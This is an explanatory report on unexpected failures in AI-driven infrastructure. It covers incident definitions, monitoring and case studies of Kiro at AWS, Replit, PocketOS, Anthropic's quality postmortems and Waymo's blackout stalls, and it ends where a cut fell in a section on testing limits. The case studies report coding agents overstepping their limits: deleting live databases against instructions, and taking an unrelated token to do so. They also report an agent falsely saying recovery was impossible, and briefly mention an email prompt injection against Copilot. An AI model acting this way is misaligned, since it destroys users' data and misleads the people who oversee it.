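# Unexpected failures in AI-driven infrastructure and the case for continuous global monitoring

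## What is an unexpected failure in AI-driven infrastructure?

AI-driven infrastructure consists of services that many people depend on and in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes decisions, takes actions or changes the software. Banks use AI to screen card payments, electricity companies use it to forecast demand, and software firms use it to write and install code. A failure is unexpected when the people who run the service did not foresee it, or when someone did but nobody acted. AI may cause all, some or none of such a failure, so any account of one has to establish what the AI did.

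### Infrastructure, models, agents and automation

Infrastructure is any system, physical or not, that other activities cannot continue without, such as the card network behind a shop's till. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) points out that the critical functions some countries recognise include the financial and electoral systems.

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into a prediction, a decision or a piece of text, without a programmer writing out the rules. For example, a bank's fraud model scores each card payment for how suspicious it looks. A large language model is an AI model that takes a request in ordinary language and writes a reply.

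An AI agent is a model connected to tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. For example, a customer-service agent might read a complaint, look up the order and issue a refund without a clerk.

Conventional automation, such as a traffic light on a timer, follows rules that people wrote in advance. Where it ends and AI begins is partly a matter of convention. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, counts even the simple if-then routines of factory controllers among AI techniques. But it concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents, because these raise more complex safety and security questions. Using "AI" only for systems that learn from data is also more helpful for tracing causes, because an engineer can't trace a learned model's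 failure to a faulty line as they can with a written rule.

Industrial plants combine all of these. According to the agencies, predictive models typically work close to the machinery, spotting odd sensor readings or forecasting when equipment will need repair. Language models typically work on the business side, sometimes with data exported from the plant. The agencies advise operators not to let language models make safety decisions, because they can produce plausible but false information.

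### Five classes of failure

In a model error, the software runs as designed but gives a wrong answer. A fraud model blocks an honest customer's card, or a legal drafting tool invents a court ruling. One cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use, which can result from a change to a factory's production process. Harm often follows only when a person relies on the answer. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates such cases from those in which the system itself acted. Of its 487 publicly disclosed events, 36 involved a person acting on an AI system's output, and real harm followed in 31 of those. The registry excludes the older kind of model that decides eligibility or ranks applicants, so it omits many errors by banks and public offices.

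An AI agent can cause damage without a person carrying out its actions. In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues attribute agent failures to a combination of the model's behaviour, the credentials and tools it holds, the untrusted text it reads and the authority people have given it. These failures can happen without an attacker. In 92 of their 487 records, nobody had set out to trigger the failure, and 87 of those 92 involved real harm. Their catalogue holds only what became public, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail.

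A serving failure leaves the model intact but breaks some part of the system that queues requests, distributes them among computers and returns the answers. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) examined 156 serious incidents on a large Microsoft platform between April and June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the program that loads and runs a model, and about two-fifths of those were timeouts. Roughly another 20% came from the underlying computers and networks. Some cases are close to model error, such as those involving invalid weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which the study includes in a separate category for faulty model settings.

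AI can also change the conditions under which other systems run, including systems that contain no AI. The clearest example is the use of AI to find software flaws. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, write that AI systems have been finding flaws faster than companies and governments can fix them since April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview. The year's count of publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in a single monthly batch in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to install patches. Each patch alters a running system, and a hurried one can break it. AI's contribution is hard to prove in a given case, because the patch would be the immediate cause and AI only an indirect one. Hendrix and Faler suggest, but do not establish, a link between hurried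 patching and outages in November 2026.

The remaining class is the failure of conventional automation without AI, such as the halt to American flights on 13 November 2026, which a contractor blamed on incompatible network routers. These failures are included partly because they are the best documented. Industries like aviation and nuclear power have systematically collected and studied their incidents, while AI has no comparable institutions. They are also included because AI systems depend on conventional automation. The Microsoft platform relies on load balancers, storage and cluster-management software that also support services without AI, so a fault in one of these can stop a language model as well as a payroll system.

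One event can fall into several classes, for instance when an agent makes a bad change to a load balancer and a chatbot goes down. Ranganathan and colleagues assigned each ambiguous incident to whichever factor appeared earliest in its written summary. When engineers labelled 31 incidents a second time, about 90% of the labels matched. But under this rule, each factor's share of incidents depends partly on the order in which the summary writers mentioned the factors.

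### Incidents, near misses and hidden faults

An incident is an event in which a system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Organisations disagree about whether AI near misses count as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a 2025 paper, counts them as incidents but found no consensus on how to define an incident as of July that year.

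The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as one or more events in which AI causes actual harm, even if only indirectly. The harm can result from the way people developed or used an AI system, or from a malfunction in it. The harm must be injury or damage to health; disruption to the running of critical infrastructure; a violation of human rights or of legal protections for fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda add that financial loss counts as harm to property, and that the events may arise from interactions between AI systems, including agents. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses.

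The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, uses a broader definition. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The harm need only be alleged because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on every fact. To decide whether an AI system is implicated, they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it.

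The guide counts an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, an event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power. It usually does not qualify if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard worked, but an operator would want to know about both events.

The definitions lead to different counts. If a criminal clones a relative's voice with AI and a bank clerk stops the victim just before the transfer, the AI Incident Database can list the event as an incident, but under the OECD's terms it is a hazard. In June 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack in which a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant, leak data. Kumar and colleagues include it in their catalogue but mark it as demonstrated, because nobody documented harm to a customer. The AI Incident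 Database would normally not count it as an incident.

The database excludes routine downtime, even when thousands of users report that a chatbot is unavailable, unless someone documents consequences beyond inconvenience. It therefore omits many serving failures, and a reader who judged AI's reliability from the database alone would undercount them. Laws that require companies to report incidents use even narrower terms, such as "serious incident" in the European Union's AI Act.

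Two further terms describe faults that can exist long before anyone reports an incident. A latent defect is a fault in a running system that has no effect until certain conditions occur. For example, a billing program that mishandles 29 February can run without problems for almost four years. In a silent failure, the system is already giving answers that are wrong or worse than before, but no error appears. A maintenance model that has lost its accuracy, for instance, can still produce a forecast every morning.

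*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) puts the time to detect a drifting model, one whose outputs have gradually shifted, at 24 to 168 hours. When a serving system runs out of memory under a burst of long requests, errors appear within seconds. An alarm that only counts error messages will catch the memory fault but miss the drift.

### Monitoring, reporting and audit

People who want to find such faults, or learn from them, have three main instruments.

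| Instrument | Who looks | At what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Chiefly the operator and its suppliers | Data on how a system is behaving | For as long as the system is in use |
| Reporting | Anyone who knows of an incident, who then tells a regulator, a supplier or the public | A particular event | After the event |
| Audit | Someone other than the team that runs the system | A system or an organisation, against stated criteria | At chosen times, before or after release |

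If a bank's fraud model were faulty, monitoring might show at three in the morning that the share of blocked payments had tripled. A report to the regulator would cover what happened and how many customers it affected. An audit months later might find that the bank had never decided who should respond to the alarm at night.

Monitoring can mean watching a live system or tracking published incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) defines incident monitoring as the systematic collection of data that lets organisations detect an incident and understand its causes. Companies that build or run AI systems use their own operational records for this, while public databases and market regulators follow news stories and public disclosures across a whole industry. Tracking published incidents is far easier to organise across borders and doesn't require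 access to live systems, which outsiders seldom have, but the information usually arrives after the harm.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on them after release and, separately, to notify authorities of serious incidents. The Act does not specify how providers should analyse the data.

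In practice the instruments depend on one another. On the Microsoft platform, automatic monitoring detected about 74% of the serious incidents, leaving roughly a quarter for people to notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a separate study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents. They also observe that mature high-risk industries collect data on near misses as part of their monitoring, and that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

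### What "unexpected" can mean

Some failures surprise everyone, but companies also have an interest in describing their own failures as unforeseeable, so such claims deserve some caution. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reported that L3Harris, the contractor responsible for the American air traffic network, said a router incompatibility had escaped "years of exhaustive technical analysis, testing and qualification". Atherton and McGregor warn their editors that primary sources can be authoritative about what an institution did and still protect it from blame.

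In other cases, somebody already knew about the weakness. For example, an operator may not yet have installed the patch for a publicly disclosed software flaw. The AI Incident Database uses the term "variant" for a new event that involves the same system as an earlier incident and has similar causes and harms. The earlier incident has already shown that such a failure is possible.

One organisation may also have knowledge that never reaches another. Signs of an AI incident may be spread among a cloud provider, a model developer and the companies that build products on the model, and Sidhu and colleagues note that none of them sees every sign. A hospital may therefore be surprised by a failure that its supplier has seen before.

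Unknown faults and neglected ones call for different remedies. Someone has to discover an unknown fault by testing the system or watching it run. If a supplier or another operator has already found the fault, the next operator needs to receive a warning and have someone with the time and authority to act on it. More monitoring by that operator may only confirm what others could have reported.

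## How do AI models and agents fail when they run live systems?

AI models and agents fail in live systems mainly when an agent takes a damaging action, a model's answers get worse without any error appearing, or a model meets conditions its designers did not plan for. Most of the documented cases are small compared with the year's largest outages, which *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. AI can also do harm indirectly. In November 2026, some of the patches for flaws that AI had found caused outages, according to *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026). The cases below directly involved a model or an agent, and each also includes an ordinary lapse in permissions, review or capacity.

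### Agents that take damaging actions

In mid-December 2025, a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, failed after engineers let Kiro, an AI coding agent Amazon had introduced that July, change a live system. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to Reuters. An environment is the set of programs, settings and computing resources on which a service runs, so deleting one can take the service offline until the environment is rebuilt. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who also linked a second December outage to Amazon's AI tools.

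Amazon published a reply blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. The fault was in a role, the cloud computing term for a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. In a statement in Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026), AWS added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure what it may do. Amazon did not say in either statement what the role permitted or whether an engineer approved the deletion.

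The damage was limited to AWS Cost Explorer in one of AWS's 39 geographic regions, in mainland China. Customers use the service to see and manage their cloud spending. Computing, storage and databases kept working, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The company called the event brief but gave no duration, so the 13-hour figure comes from the newspaper's sources. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false".

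The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon's reply, which GeekWire described as unusually pointed, disputed the cause but did not deny that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon argued that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the error but responded that an AI agent made this one. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are an ordinary lapse, since a careless engineer with the same role could have caused the same outage. But if the Financial Times account is accurate, the agent chose a drastic way to make the change, and that choice was specific to AI. Amazon's main published remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, addresses the permissions lapse. It also suggests that one engineer could previously have given the tool such access without a colleague's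 approval.

The Replit case of July 2025 is harder to blame on permissions alone, because the agent acted against explicit instructions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was running a 12-day coding experiment on Replit when the platform's agent deleted his live database during a code freeze. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the agent always to show proposed changes before making them. The agent then gave him false information about the damage. In posts that LatestLY reprinted, Lemkin first wrote that he had been told a rollback (restoring an earlier copy of the data) was impossible, and later that the rollback had worked. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

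If Lemkin had believed the message, he might have given up on data he could still recover. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", and many headlines repeated the word. A language model generates explanations of its own actions the same way it generates any other text, and this agent had just been wrong about the rollback. A log of the commands it ran would be much better evidence of what happened.

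Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database and that this should never be possible. "Production" means the live system, and "development" means the place where programmers try out changes. Keeping them apart is an old precaution, and Lemkin recalled that his technology chief had taught him never to touch the production database. Replit began to separate the two automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. NDTV reported that Masad also promised a refund and a postmortem. The missing separation was an ordinary design lapse, but the disregarded instruction and the false report about recovery were specific to AI.

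For a case from 2026, both the customer and its cloud provider have published accounts. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates it to 24 April. PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described how Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The following steps led to the loss:

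1. The agent met a mismatch in its login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which is a disk in the cloud.
2. To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task.
3. Crane's company had created that token to add and remove web domains, but the token also carried the authority to delete storage.
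4. The agent sent a single command to Railway, the cloud provider, which deleted the production database without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms, his customers, reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

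Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by Abdelwahab on the company's blog. He confirmed most of Crane's account but differed on two points. Crane had written that Railway offered no tokens with narrower powers. Abdelwahab listed several levels of access but conceded that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that his recent backups had been deleted with the volume. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies off site. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while deletions through the older route that the agent used took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route.

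The broad token and the instant deletion were latent defects that were dangerous even without AI, since an automated script with the same token could have deleted the same database. But a script does only what somebody wrote, and it would not have searched an unrelated file for a token. Abdelwahab identified the difference as interpretation, because nobody told the agent to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else.

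Crane's project also had written rules for the agent, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. He concluded that such rules are only advice, and that the token system and the provider's software have to enforce the limits. A written instruction also failed in the Replit case, which supports his conclusion. Neither case shows how often such rules fail, because the news rarely covers agents that obey them. The deletions have continued. In October 2026, Landymore reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an agent had erased the final cut of a Swedish reality competition.

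An agent can also cause damage through a person who follows its advice. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) draws on Financial Times reporting about four serious incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week. An engineer reportedly acted on inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an old internal wiki. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineering team's user error caused it and the company's systems let the error spread too far. It added that the newspaper had corrected some of its first claims. If the report about the wiki is accurate, AI supplied the bad advice, but the spread of the error was an ordinary lapse in Amazon's systems.

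### Models that get worse without an error

Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes of losing his database, but when a model's answers merely get worse, the operator can take weeks to find out why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults that degraded the answers of Claude, the company's family of AI models, in August and September 2025. The faults were in the systems that serve the models to users, and Anthropic said it had not deliberately reduced quality to save capacity.

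| Fault | Began | Claude models affected | Share of requests | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first; 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September |
| Stray characters and errors in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published | 28 August for the Opus models, 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
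| Compiler fault in choosing words | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a context window of one million tokens. A context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once, and a token is a word or part of a word. The misrouted requests got worse answers. Then, on 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones.

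About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A low error rate per request can affect that many people because each of them sends many requests. At a rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 50 independent requests would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one being misrouted. The actual requests were not independent because the routing was "sticky", so someone whose first request reached the wrong server would probably stay on it for follow-up questions. Some users therefore got many poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing. The fault was much rarer on other companies' clouds. It affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock at its peak and under 0.0004% of requests on Google's Vertex AI.

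The stray characters came from a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. A model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and picking one, usually from the most likely. The wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should almost never have appeared. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, or an obvious syntax error in code.

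The fault in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, had a longer history. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, because parts of the calculation ran at different levels of numerical precision and could identify different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Even then, whether the bug appeared depended on which operations had run before it and whether debugging tools were on.

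Users began to complain in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to a single cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

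Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks and spot checks and releases changes to a small group first, but these tests did not settle whether Claude's answers had become worse either. The benchmarks missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach a correct answer. Anthropic also admitted relying too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary even when nothing is wrong. Privacy rules limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the bad answers harder to reproduce. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an entry on its public status page, records the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the routing fault began.

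Misrouted requests, a wrong setting and a compiler bug are ordinary software faults, as is the lapse of review that lets engineers remove a workaround without knowing everything it does. The AI-specific problem was that the servers kept producing fluent answers. A question can have many acceptable answers, and a language model generates words partly at random, so one poor reply is weak evidence of a fault. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and planning to run them continuously on its live systems.

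A similar problem appeared within seven months, this time in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude directly, was unaffected, so checks on the API alone would not have revealed the problem.

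On 4 March, Anthropic lowered how much the model reasons by default before answering, because long pauses had made the program look frozen. The company's tests had shown slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits. Anthropic told users about the change when it made it, but they disliked the trade-off, and the company reversed it on 7 April.

The change of 26 March contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can check why it made each edit. To cut costs, engineers meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but the program cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users complained that it was forgetful and repeated itself. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's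 own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models to review. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The most clearly AI-specific fault in either postmortem began on 16 April, when Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The line told Claude to keep its text between actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. The request for shorter messages had made the model worse at programming, which nobody could have established by reading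 the line. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

InfoQ (2026) pointed to a more ordinary reason why employees missed the problems: they were using different versions of the program from the public. Meanwhile, an outsider, Stella Laurenzo, had found evidence of the decline in 6,852 Claude Code session files, which showed that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. The postmortem does not confirm everything in her analysis, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms matched closely. That match matters because almost everything else known about the two episodes comes from Anthropic.

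### Models that meet conditions outside their design

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis in the city treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The company had planned for dark lights, but not for so many at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day.

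When a Waymo car cannot determine whether it is safe to cross a junction with failed traffic lights, it can send a request to a remote worker, and it waits for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo (2026) told its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, that this time the first lights failed at around noon and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and the answers slowed down. Some cars waited at junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

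Delays grow when requests arrive faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose that workers can answer 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, nobody waits long, but at 80 the queue grows by ten every minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. The real rates are not public, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were also blocking others, and that such a jam is difficult to clear if the operator treats each car as independent.

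Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. One car could stop several times, but some accounts, including one from the county transportation authority, SFCTA, misreported the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo said the total also includes stops for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion.

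At a regulatory conference on 9 January, a Waymo representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company claimed then that its data on stops was confidential, but released the totals three weeks later. The city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline Waymo provides for them, and one spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold.

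These figures could be too high or too low. The city's staff were too busy to record every case, and the agency conceded that it could not easily separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, but the city's records show at least four such incidents.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The record mostly supports him. Waymo had too few people to answer the requests and kept the service running for nearly an hour after they began piling up. It had also had a warning about the hotline on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called it five times during an emergency without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with that problem only after the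 mayor sent a text message.

Part of the failure was nevertheless specific to AI. Human drivers at a junction with dark signals decide independently, and one driver's hesitation does not delay a driver across town. Waymo's cars run the same driving system and rely on the same group of remote workers, so the conditions that made one car request remote help made many others request it too. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, acknowledged at a city hearing in March 2026 that the system's caution at dark signals had contributed to the failure.

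Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests they send. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also sets off an internal alert so that staff can step in earlier. The company said it had improved its staffing for large incidents and given its hotline workers more training, but at the March hearing it would not say how many staff it had added. It also would not commit to connecting its software to the fire department's "avoid the area" notices, which would keep the cars away from emergencies. A California law required operators to provide, by 1 July 2026, a line on which emergency workers could reach a person within 30 seconds.

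## Why does testing before release miss these failures?

Testing before release misses failures for four main reasons. Some faults are too rare to appear in a practical number of tests, and others appear only when several conditions coincide. People use the system in ways that differ from the test, and the system keeps changing after the test ends. Each argument has limits, and engineers can partly overcome each problem.

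### Rare faults and small samples

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of requests, independently each time. The chance that n tests all pass is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest plausible p after n passes, testers usually set this chance to 5% and solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

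After 100,000 clean tests, a company can therefore claim only that its system fails on fewer than 3 requests in 100,000. If customers send 100 million requests a day, that rate allows up to 3,000 failures a day. A fault that occurs once in a million requests has a 9.5% chance of appearing in those 100,000 tests (1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.095), but in use it would occur about 100 times a day. The company would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

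Many software companies can afford three million tests, but testing becomes impractical when a single failure can kill people. Butler and Finelli (1993), two NASA researchers, showed this for aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. Engineers who ran a single copy until it failed would wait 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

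Butler and Finelli also checked whether the record of past repairs could shorten the wait. In an earlier experiment, programmers removed six bugs from a program, and its failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

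These figures depend on how often a system acts and how fast engineers can test it. By the same calculation, a system that handles one input a day and takes a tenth of a second per input to test needs only about 1.3 years of testing. AI models that run on many computers at once are also easier to test in bulk than aircraft. But someone has to check each answer, which, as Butler and Finelli pointed out, often takes longer than producing it. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one-in-a-million failure.

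Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating how much confidence a period without failure justifies. If an observer knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is 50%. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 9,000 is only 10%. An observer with good prior reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

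In one study of large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. If 1.8 million computers ran such a program, each of those faults would cause an error somewhere about once a day. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

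*Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applies the same statistics to self-driving cars. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. Other aims require far more driving, while comparing injury or crash rates requires less because injuries and crashes are more common than deaths.

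| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate lower than the human one, if the cars are really 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

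A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the shortest of the distances given for deaths and about 500 years to cover the longest.

Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and it reported 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. That is almost the mileage Kalra and Paddock asked for, but Waymo accumulated it by operating the service, not by testing before release. Waymo also counts serious injuries and deaths together, so its comparison does not show whether the death rate alone is lower. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Crash rates also leave out other failures, such as cars stopping at dark traffic lights during a power cut.

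Testers can predict some rare failures without waiting for them. Developers usually test a language model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while users send billions a day. A model may refuse a dangerous request on one attempt and answer it on another, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test request. They fitted a trend to the ten riskiest requests and extended it to much larger sets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method works only if the test requests resemble later ones and testers have named the behaviour in advance, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This makes it more useful for known dangers than for unexpected ones.

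### Conditions that coincide

Software usually fails because of what Littlewood and Strigini called "specific, non-obvious combinations of events", whereas a beam breaks when the load on it gets too heavy. The compiler fault that degraded Claude's answers in 2025, for example, occurred only when several conditions were met at once.

A fault might occur only when a traffic peak, a running backup and a server repair coincide. If each condition holds 5% of the time, independently of the others, all three hold 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125% of the time, or about 1.1 hours a year. If that time comes in a single stretch, a week-long test has only about a 2% chance of including it. But if 10,000 sites run the same software, an average of 1.25 sites meet all three conditions at any moment.

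This calculation's weak point is that it assumes the conditions are independent, when conditions in real infrastructure often share a cause. A heatwave, for example, can raise electricity demand and strain a data centre's cooling at the same time. If one cause always produced all three conditions together, they would coincide for 438 hours a year instead of one, and if any two excluded each other, all three would never coincide. The one-hour figure illustrates how easily a test can miss a coincidence, but it is not an estimate for a real system.

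Butler and Finelli showed that assuming failures are independent can badly mislead engineers. Some critical systems run three versions of a program, written by separate teams, and act on the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one explanation is that some inputs are difficult for everyone. For the same reason, an operator who has one AI model check another's work should expect the models to share some mistakes.

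Testers can combine conditions deliberately instead of waiting for them to coincide. Twenty known conditions form 1,140 combinations of three, which an automated test might work through overnight. Two hundred conditions form about 1.3 million, and these still include only the conditions that somebody thought of.

### Use that differs from the test

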